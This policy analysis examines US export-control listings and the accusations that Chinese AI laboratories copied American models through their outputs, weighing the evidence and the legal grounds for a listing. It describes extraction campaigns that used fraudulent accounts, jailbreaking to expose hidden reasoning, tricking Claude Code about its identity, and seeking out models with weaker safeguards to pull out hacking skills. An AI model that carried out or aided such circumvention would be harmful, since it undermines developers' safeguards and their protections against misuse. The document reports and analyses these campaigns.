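None of the seven entries carries the Footnote 4 designation. McGuire noticed this while reading the notice aloud in *Jensen Returns*, a podcast episode published by Schneider. He argued that without the designation, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors.

His argument depends on where Nvidia's chips are made. Nvidia designs them in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so Megaspeed's entry covers it only if some rule makes it subject to the EAR. A Footnote 4 designation would make it subject to them. McGuire said that Commerce had previously used the designation for Chinese companies it listed over access to advanced AI chips, and had left it out of Megaspeed's entry either by mistake or to keep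 the restrictions narrow.

But a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, Section 734.9(h) of the EAR, already covers the most advanced chips worldwide, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it amended the regulations on November 19. An advanced Nvidia chip from Taiwan is therefore subject to the EAR, and Megaspeed's entry requires a license for all items subject to the EAR. Tom's Hardware concluded that the listing should cut Megaspeed off from such chips even without Footnote 4, though it was unclear whether Commerce had left the designation out on purpose.

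McGuire acknowledged that a license was already required under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security published on November 19. The rule covers advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. McGuire therefore asked what the listing added. Tom's Hardware answered that it adds the presumption of denial, since the rule requires a license but does not ban the trade.

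McGuire's claim is too strong for the most advanced chips, but he is right that there is a gap. Without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some foreign-made hardware that no other rule covers, such as less powerful AI processors and the networking chips that connect servers in a data center. Its entry also depends on the worldwide rule, so it would cover fewer foreign-made chips if BIS narrowed that rule. Footnote 4 would have covered those chips separately.

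The Sophgo notice suggests that the omission may not have been a mistake. BIS accused Sophgo's companies both of helping to develop advanced chips and of posing a risk of diversion, but it tied the designation only to chip development. Megaspeed rents out chips that other companies designed, so on that reasoning it would not have qualified.

Neither side's argument settles how BIS will treat license applications, since officials can still grant a license under a presumption of denial. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who appeared on the podcast with McGuire, worried that Trump might direct BIS to issue licenses despite the November 19 rule. Trump could do the same for a listed company. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed, if it continues, may do more than a listing to stop direct sales, but it does not bind other suppliers.

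### What BIS cites and what it imposes

The table covers the listings from January 2025 and November 2026. In all 34 entries, BIS required a license for everything subject to the EAR and set a presumption of denial. It made no exceptions, whereas in 2019 it had allowed the surveillance companies a narrow case-by-case review for certain items.

| Listed group | Entries | Stated reason | Footnote 4 |
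|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (January 2025) | 10 | Advancing China's military modernization through AI research | None |
| RSLaser (January 2025) | 1 | Helping to develop lithography for chips with military uses | None |
| Sophgo (January 2025) | 16 | Helping to develop chips for weapons and surveillance, supplying public security agencies, and risk of diversion to Huawei | All 16 |
| Megaspeed, its related companies and Apex (November 2026) | 7 | Significant risk of diverting advanced chips | None |

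BIS used Footnote 4 for fewer than half of these entries, and only for the group it accused of developing advanced chips. The foundry restrictions on the chip designers listed in October 2023 fit the same pattern. The March 2025 listings are harder to classify because ABC News reported that the companies were subject to a foreign direct product rule but did not say which one.

In each notice, BIS described the company's role or the risk it posed but left out the shipments, dates and contracts that might have supported the accusation. It was most specific about Sophgo, naming Huawei as the likely recipient of diverted goods. More detailed evidence came from other sources, such as the press reports about the chip in Huawei's processor and the joint statement on Megaspeed.

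BIS's stated reasons also concern what the companies do with technology or whom they supply. BIS did not accuse Zhipu of taking its models from anyone or discuss their origin in the notice. A laboratory accused of copying an American model could therefore be listed much as Zhipu was, for supporting the military. If BIS followed its January 2025 practice, it would add Footnote 4 only if the laboratory also helped to develop chips.

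## What are foreign AI developers accused of taking from American models?

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of training their own models on answers from its Claude models. It claims that they asked Claude millions of questions through accounts they were not allowed to have, or bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic does not accuse any of them of stealing the models themselves. Two of the seven, Zhipu and SenseTime, were already on the Entity List for other conduct when Anthropic accused them.

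### Stolen weights, copied outputs and permitted distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the complete model, and American developers have spent heavily on protecting their weights. Copying a model through its outputs avoids those defenses because the weights never leave the developer's computers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

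The benefit a copier's model gets from an American model's outputs depends on what the copier asked, how often it asked, and how good its own model already was.

Developers also distill openly and with permission. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller ones and published them. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3.

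The training works the same way in all these cases, so the dispute is about permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A laboratory in Beijing therefore breaks Anthropic's rules by using Claude at all. Training a rival model on Claude's answers is a separate breach.

The accusers do not all define the misconduct the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorization, which could include a campaign by an American startup. CNAS counts only copying done for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. Neither definition clearly covers a laboratory that has permission to distill a Chinese open-weight model whose maker distilled Claude without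 permission. CNAS warns that this kind of distillation can spread the gains from unauthorized copying through China's AI industry.

### How a model's answers enter training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In *post-training*, the developer refines the model. One method is *supervised fine-tuning*, which shows the model a problem and a good answer, then adjusts the weights to make each token of that answer more likely. Another is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward when it succeeds.

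A developer distilling its own model can train a smaller model to match the probabilities that the original gives to every possible next token. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information. CNAS describes four ways to use that text in training, and Anthropic says it has caught Chinese laboratories using all four.

**Synthetic data.** To train a model to write better software, a laboratory needs many programming tasks with good solutions. It can have a stronger model write both, then train on this synthetic data as if experts had written it. Anthropic says that Xiaomi, the phone maker that also develops the MiMo models, had Claude write both sides of conversations between a programmer and an AI assistant.

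Some foreign developers are accused of taking reasoning traces, the steps that current models work through before they answer a hard problem. A model learns almost nothing from training on only the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can learn a method from the working. Many American developers therefore hide these steps or show only a summary. Anthropic says that Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning and converted it into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

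**Data cleaning.** Training data contains duplicates, errors and junk, and a strong model can remove them. Anthropic says that over ten days in June, Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges through Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected from Claude.

In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. Reinforcement learning needs grades like these to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable judge to tell whether a model has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features.

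"Copying" does not describe cleaning and grading well. When Claude only grades another model's answers, the training data need not include any of Claude's own writing, although its judgments shape what the other model learns. All four methods also save the laboratory computing power, because the work runs on the American company's servers.

### The first accusations, February 2026

OpenAI complained to Congress first, in a memo that TechInformed dates to February 12. It told members of the House committee on competition with China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models and those of other American laboratories. The attempts included "new, obfuscated methods", according to the memo as quoted by Defense One (2026). OpenAI had been raising the issue since early 2025.

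On February 23, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

A single request for help with data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic said it recognized the campaigns by the volume of near-identical requests, which came from hundreds of coordinated accounts and targeted the same few abilities. It linked the accounts to companies mainly through network addresses and the technical data attached to each request, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, while data from the Moonshot accounts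 matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic gave more detail than BIS usually does in a listing notice, but it did not publish the account records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls. It argued in the same post that people had mistaken fast Chinese progress for proof that the controls do not work, and that much of that progress came from American models.

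The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's Reuters report, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*.

Google reported a similar campaign against its Gemini models that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning. It did not say who was responsible.

### The White House memorandum, April 2026

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal departments National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill leading American models. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions)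 to expose proprietary information.

Kratsios wrote that models made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He was concerned that foreign companies could sell products that appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he added that distillation lets these companies remove security measures from the resulting models.

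He promised that the administration would work with American companies to identify the campaigns, share information with them, and hold the foreign companies accountable. The memorandum came out shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May, where Axios expected him to seek economic concessions (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The memorandum names no company, but the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable and asked American diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

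The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". This general statement does not address the accounts or figures that Anthropic published.

### Larger numbers over the summer

In a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using about 25,000 fake accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware and Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model, and Moonshot has denied the accusation.

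On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad). The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*. This is a weaker claim than saying the government directed the activity.

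The list in Anthropic's September report differs from the agencies' list by including Xiaomi and SenseTime and leaving out StepFun. The table gives Anthropic's February and September figures, with a daily average calculated from each September figure.

| Laboratory | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
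| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
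| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | | |

The five September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. The five figures cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which laboratory was the most active. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek made more than three times as many requests per day. On an average day in July, DeepSeek made nearly six times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in the whole February campaign.

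The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June letter gives 28.8 million exchanges for April to June, and the September report gives over 151 million for May to July. Either the campaign grew very quickly in the summer or Anthropic later attributed more traffic to Alibaba.

The totals also include more than training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. One of the customers whose data reached Anthropic, whom it judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, was analyzing camera footage of one person's movements. The accusation of secret forwarding is serious, but it is different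 from an accusation of distillation.

The evidence against SenseTime and MiniMax, the two laboratories for which there are no figures, is less direct. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. It also says that MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models but does not offer MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect users' conversations for training, which is plausible but not proven. Prosecuting SenseTime over bought transcripts would raise the same problem of proof as the Jinhua case.

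Anthropic's accusation against Zhipu bears most directly on national security. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of leading American models. Zhipu allegedly tried Fable first, found that its safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

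### How much text is that?

An exchange can be one line or a whole program, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of training data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That is roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, its January 2025 model.

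The February total is therefore 23 to 62 times the size of R1's fine-tuning data. CNAS says that even a third of the total would exceed the fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude.

The three companies did not take equal shares, however. If the same number of tokens per exchange applies to each, the estimates are:

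- **MiniMax:** 122 to 325 billion tokens, or 19 to 51 times R1's fine-tuning data.
- **Moonshot:** 32 to 85 billion tokens, or 5 to 13 times.
- **DeepSeek:** 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, or between a fifth and three-fifths.

According to the February figures, DeepSeek did not take enough from Claude to rebuild even its own earlier fine-tuning set. The July figure is much larger, at 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, which would come to between 113 and 303 billion tokens at the same rate per exchange.

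These estimates are rough. A long programming task can produce many pages, while grading, which Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for, may produce only a score. A laboratory would probably also discard many of the answers before training on the rest. The comparison with R1 shows only that the campaigns were large enough to matter for fine-tuning.

### How much does distillation contribute?

American officials have described distillation's contribution differently. In April Kratsios wrote that distilled models fall short of the originals. In September the three agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI, according to CyberScoop. Both can be true, since a company could rely on distillation and still end up with a weaker model. But the agencies' claim is much stronger, and it is hard to establish from the number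 of requests alone.

CNAS argues that distillation matters a great deal, mainly because these companies are capable and face fierce competition, so putting this much effort into something that did not work would be a remarkable mistake. This is good evidence that distillation has some value to them, but weaker evidence that the value is large, because a company will accept a small gain if it is cheap. Anthropic says that many of the accounts ran on stolen payment cards and credentials, so the laboratories may have paid well below the normal price. Moonshot and DeepSeek also had another reason to use Claude if, as Anthropic says, they were showing its answers to their customers.

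CNAS adds three other pieces of evidence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. Epoch AI found meaningful improvements on particular tests in limited measurements of publicly available distilled models. China also has few companies that sell expert-written training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere. The two statements show that distillation is common but not how much it improves the models. The shortage of data companies has other possible explanations, such as developers producing the data themselves.

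Anthropic says that in its own experiments, models improved significantly after training on fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also says that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if the exchanges barely cover those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic is better placed than most organizations to run such experiments, but it gave no figures for the results, and the size of the effect would depend on the model it started with.

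The strongest reason for doubt is that a developer that distills another company's model still has to pre-train a good base model, which takes data, engineers and a great deal of computing power. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. A lab that had already built a strong model might gain only a few months from Claude's answers, while one with a weak model might not be able to make full use of them.

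### Why outsiders cannot measure the gain

A clean test of how much the distilled data helped would train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with that data and once without it. According to CNAS, outsiders would need the laboratory's base model, its private training data, and the distilled data, which is scattered across several American companies' systems. Analysts have none of these. Even if they did, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

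The result would also go out of date quickly. Early campaigns collected reasoning, while later ones also used American models for cleaning and grading. An experiment on one of these methods is weak evidence about the others, or about the same method on much longer tasks.

Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on tests of abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if Chinese companies had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had concentrated their limited budgets on the skills customers pay for.

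If Anthropic's account of the forwarded requests is right, some comparisons may be flawed, because someone who tested DeepSeek's model through the company's own service could have been testing Claude part of the time. Testers can avoid this problem by running the model on independent hardware, but only if the developer has published its weights.

Anthropic can see what a laboratory asked Claude and what Claude answered, but it normally cannot see how the laboratory used the answers. It can sometimes learn more because the laboratories also used Claude for programming. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation work and then start and monitor the training runs. Such evidence can show that a laboratory trained on Claude's answers, but not how good its model would have been without them.

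## Does copying a model through its outputs meet the legal test?

The End-User Review Committee could probably list a company that copies a model through its outputs and win if the company sued. The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe specific facts, and it has wide freedom to decide what harms American interests. It is less clear whether such a listing would be well founded, because the evidence that laboratories took outputs by deception is much stronger than the evidence that this damages national security.

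After the accusations of February 2026, two policy papers supported listing. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the committee consider it. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, from Just Security, proposes a longer plan that starts with listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government would consider sanctions and the Entity List when foreign companies' conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*.

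### The party

BIS can list any foreign company or person, so the laboratories clearly qualify. But while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an entry covers only the companies it names, so BIS has to choose them carefully. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI gave full company names for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. They accused Alibaba Group as a whole, although its Qwen laboratory is a small part of a very large business. BIS would have to decide whether to list the group or the laboratory.

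A laboratory copying an American model often reaches it through a reseller. The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", which resell access to American models and hide where the requests come from. According to IAPS, one such network ran 20,000 of the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February. BIS could list a foreign reseller in its own right, as it listed sellers of hacking tools in 2021, but it could not list an American cloud company that carried the same requests.

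Resellers also make it harder to prove who sent which requests. The network with 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones, according to Just Security, so the committee could not attribute all of the network's traffic to one laboratory.

### The facts

The committee needs facts that it can state about the particular company. The accusations against Moonshot come closest to providing them. On July 22, 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3 and had built an internal platform that let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection", as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. OpenAI has since said that it disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to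 people associated with Moonshot, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. OpenAI also told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Facts like these, if true, are specific enough for the regulation, but some of the published details are inconsistent. The three agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025. It may have used the newer models to train later versions of its models, but the agencies' dates would still be wrong.

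The timing also casts some doubt on the claim about Fable and K3. When Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July 2026, the public had had access to Fable for about three weeks at most because of the June shutdown. Hamit reports that some industry experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. Moonshot told Chinese media that the improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last weeks of post-training, when a developer can add new data fairly quickly. That would support the charge that Moonshot copied from Fable, but not a claim that K3 is essentially a copy.

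Much of this evidence comes from companies that compete with those they accuse, a point Beijing emphasizes more than any other. In a reply translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Chinese official said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases.

The accusers can answer that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported campaigns against their own systems, and that federal agencies have since made similar accusations. But the agencies' account is not fully independent, because one of their examples, MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, had already appeared in Anthropic's February report. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence for their inference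 that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness."

Bessent told Fox Business that officials were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies which model wrote a text. Such evidence would depend less on the accusers, because outsiders who knew the pattern could look for it in any Chinese model with published weights, without seeing account records. AFP quoted no example from Bessent.

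The committee can list a company without publishing any of this evidence, and after the Esquel ruling a court is unlikely to require publication. But because the September advisory contained errors, the voting members should ask Anthropic and OpenAI for the underlying records and have government technicians check them.

### Is the conduct contrary to national security?

None of the regulation's five examples covers copying, so the committee would have to explain why copying is contrary to American interests. IAPS and Just Security offer three main explanations.

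The military explanation is strongest for DeepSeek. Both papers cite the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. According to Just Security, the foundation found dozens of contracts in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sought systems built on DeepSeek's models. IAPS also cites a CSET study of more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals. The study found that the PLA was seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's.

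These documents are good evidence that the Chinese army wants DeepSeek's models, but poor evidence that copying made the models more useful to it. The requests in the CSET study date from 2023 and 2024, before DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. A defense contractor can also download DeepSeek's published weights without the company's help. The agencies themselves were cautious about the military effect. They warned that advances in Chinese models could enhance military and cyberattack capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*.

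Neither paper cites a PLA contract for Moonshot or MiniMax. The argument about these two companies rests on military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian industry into defense work. That argument would apply to nearly every Chinese technology company, but the regulation requires facts about the party itself. Anthropic makes the only more direct allegation, that a customer whose requests Moonshot or DeepSeek forwarded to Claude was probably affiliated with the PLA. The allegation concerns a single customer, and Anthropic made the identification itself.

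The second explanation concerns safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability but lose some of its safeguards. If the laboratory then publishes the weights, anyone can use the model to plan cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons.

Distillation could well strip out safeguards, since a laboratory that wants programming skill has little reason to collect refusals. But any laboratory decides how much safety training to give its own model, and one that skips it could release an equally dangerous model built entirely from its own data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation strips out safeguards, whether it improves dangerous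 abilities, and whether existing open-weight models already give the same help. He thinks the government should hold off on stronger measures until it has the answers.

According to Axios, Kratsios warned in April that copying can remove protections meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That complaint is about political bias and has little to do with weapons.

The third explanation, that copying gets around the chip controls, fits export control law best because it identifies harm to those controls. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. The chip controls exist to preserve that lead. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers benefits from computing power it could not have bought.

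How much it benefits is uncertain. IAPS says only that distillation "partially" circumvents the controls and repeats Anthropic's point that copying at scale also takes a lot of computing. Events in late 2026 suggest that copying is a limited substitute for chips, because losing access to chips still appears to slow model releases. After Washington extended its chip controls to overseas data centers, Reuters reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation would mostly affect post-training for intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

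Both papers also cite commercial damage. IAPS cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, which they need to recover from paying customers. Neither paper estimates the revenue lost to copying. Lost revenue is not in itself a national security harm. Commerce recognized this when it justified listing Fujian Jinhua by the threat to the military's suppliers. The committee would have to argue that cheap copies will reduce investment until the United States loses its lead.

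IAPS accepts that people disagree about how well distillation works, and that a stronger model's answers don't always improve the model trained on them, but it argues for a precautionary response anyway. The regulation's wording gives that argument limited support. A company can be listed for posing a "significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to American interests, but this covers uncertainty about whether the company will become involved, not about whether the activities are harmful.

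Foreign policy is an easier basis for a listing, and the Esquel ruling allows it. The White House and the State Department have both made opposition to large-scale covert distillation part of American policy, so the committee could rely on that policy without measuring how much any model gained. This would be legally safe but rather circular, because the government would in effect be listing a company for conduct it had itself declared to be against its policy.

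### Is it theft?

Kratsios and Bessent both describe the conduct as theft of intellectual property. Existing law gives them limited support.

Copyright is the weakest basis. It protects a model's software code, which a distiller never sees. It protects text only if a human contributed enough to it, and Claude's answers are mostly Claude's work. Sokhansanj warns that treating outputs as the developer's property would give AI companies control over text they did not write. He also finds patents a poor fit, and notes that leading American labs have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

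Trade-secret law is more promising. It protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A single answer from a model is hardly a secret, since any customer can obtain one. The better argument is that taking answers in large quantities could still break the law. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a claim proceed against a defendant who had collected many online life insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up one quote. Sokhansanj thinks the case is of limited help because it also involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. IAPS concedes that treating a model's extracted abilities as a trade secret would be "a novel interpretation".

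He wrote in July that the analysis would change if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, and that there was no evidence they had. The evidence has since changed somewhat. OpenAI's claim about Moonshot concerns protected reasoning, and SecureWorld reports that the agencies say DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step despite the providers' restrictions. The steps a model writes when asked may not be the same as the reasoning its developer hides. If they are, the trade-secret claim is stronger than it was in July.

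Distillers break contracts, because American developers forbid distillation in their terms of service. A breach normally leads to a closed account or a civil claim. Sokhansanj objects that calling every breach of terms theft would leave the word without limits. He sees a stronger basis in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that law narrowly, so merely breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime. But in *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who got into records on a public website by entering other people's credentials. Anthropic's allegation that many accounts ran on stolen credentials looks much more like *Cuomo* than like an ordinary breach of terms.

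Lee (2026) likewise holds in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal question depends on how the distiller got access and which contracts or statutes limited that access.

None of this prevents a listing, because the committee does not need to find that a company broke any law. But it should affect how BIS words the notice. Calling the conduct "theft of intellectual property" would commit the government to a legal theory that no court has accepted for distillation. BIS could instead write that the company used false identities and other people's credentials to extract restricted capabilities, and continued after the provider banned it. That is easier to prove, and it would not cover ordinary customers who break the terms of service.

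### Do American companies do the same?

AI companies distill their own models and each other's, and academic researchers commonly distill commercial models, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies." OpenAI cited the admission when it announced it was pulling its models from the programming tool Cursor, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

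Sokhansanj used Anthropic's February figures to argue that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might be within this normal range. The argument was reasonable in July, but Anthropic's far higher September count for DeepSeek has made it out of date.

American developers also trained their models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. After Anthropic's February report, Musk said the company was itself "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security argues that the cases differ in three ways: the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, they operate in a country that channels commercial technology to its army, and copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts.

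The reply is persuasive on the fake accounts, but the other two differences are about where the company is based. If the committee would leave a Paris startup that copied Claude through fake accounts to Anthropic's lawyers, then the real objection to DeepSeek is its link to the Chinese state, and BIS should give that as the reason. The regulation covers only foreign parties, so BIS can treat American and foreign copiers differently in any case.

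### Does an export restriction fit the conduct?

A listing restricts what others may send to the laboratory, but the laboratory is accused of opening accounts and asking questions. Unless Washington treats access to a model as an export, a listing would not require Anthropic to close those accounts. A comment in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* argues that you "can't stop software at the border" and that hardening your own defenses is better protection.

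Supporters have two answers. One is that a laboratory needs chips to train a model on the outputs it has collected. In January 2026 the administration moved license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to commercial companies in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Just Security notes that a listing would restore the presumption for the listed company. A listing would therefore affect the training, but only for chips the laboratory buys openly.

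The other answer is deterrence. IAPS argues that the laboratories knew they were breaking the rules and went ahead because the expected consequences were trivial. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as a punishment or a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation. Two earlier listings provide a little evidence. BIS listed SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic accuses both of training on Claude's answers after they were listed. But neither was listed for copying, so neither could expect to get off the list by stopping.

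### Copying alone, or copying as an added reason

BIS could list a laboratory for copying alone, which it has never done. Alternatively, it could list the laboratory for helping the Chinese military or obtaining restricted chips, and cite copying as an additional reason. How well the published allegations support each option varies considerably among the three laboratories in Just Security's plan.

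| Allegation | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Staff wrote code to collect outputs and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The agencies say it trained R1 and V3 on American models' outputs | Distilled Fable for Kimi K3 on a purpose-built platform, and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 | Distilled Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model, and tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product |
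| Chips | Tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. A US official says it trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips | Acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand | Nothing specific in Just Security or IAPS |
| Military | A US official says it supports military and intelligence operations. Army contracts call for its models | Nothing specific in Just Security or IAPS | Nothing specific in Just Security or IAPS |
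| Company's response | Reuters could not reach it in June | Denies that K3's gains came from distillation | Did not immediately respond in February |

DeepSeek is the easiest case for mixed grounds. The committee had already approved its listing in 2025, and the allegations of military support and shell companies reported by The Straits Times do not depend on copying. BIS could reuse the sentence it wrote about Zhipu and add one about copying. If the copying evidence proved unreliable, as some of the agencies' dates have, the rest of the case would stand.

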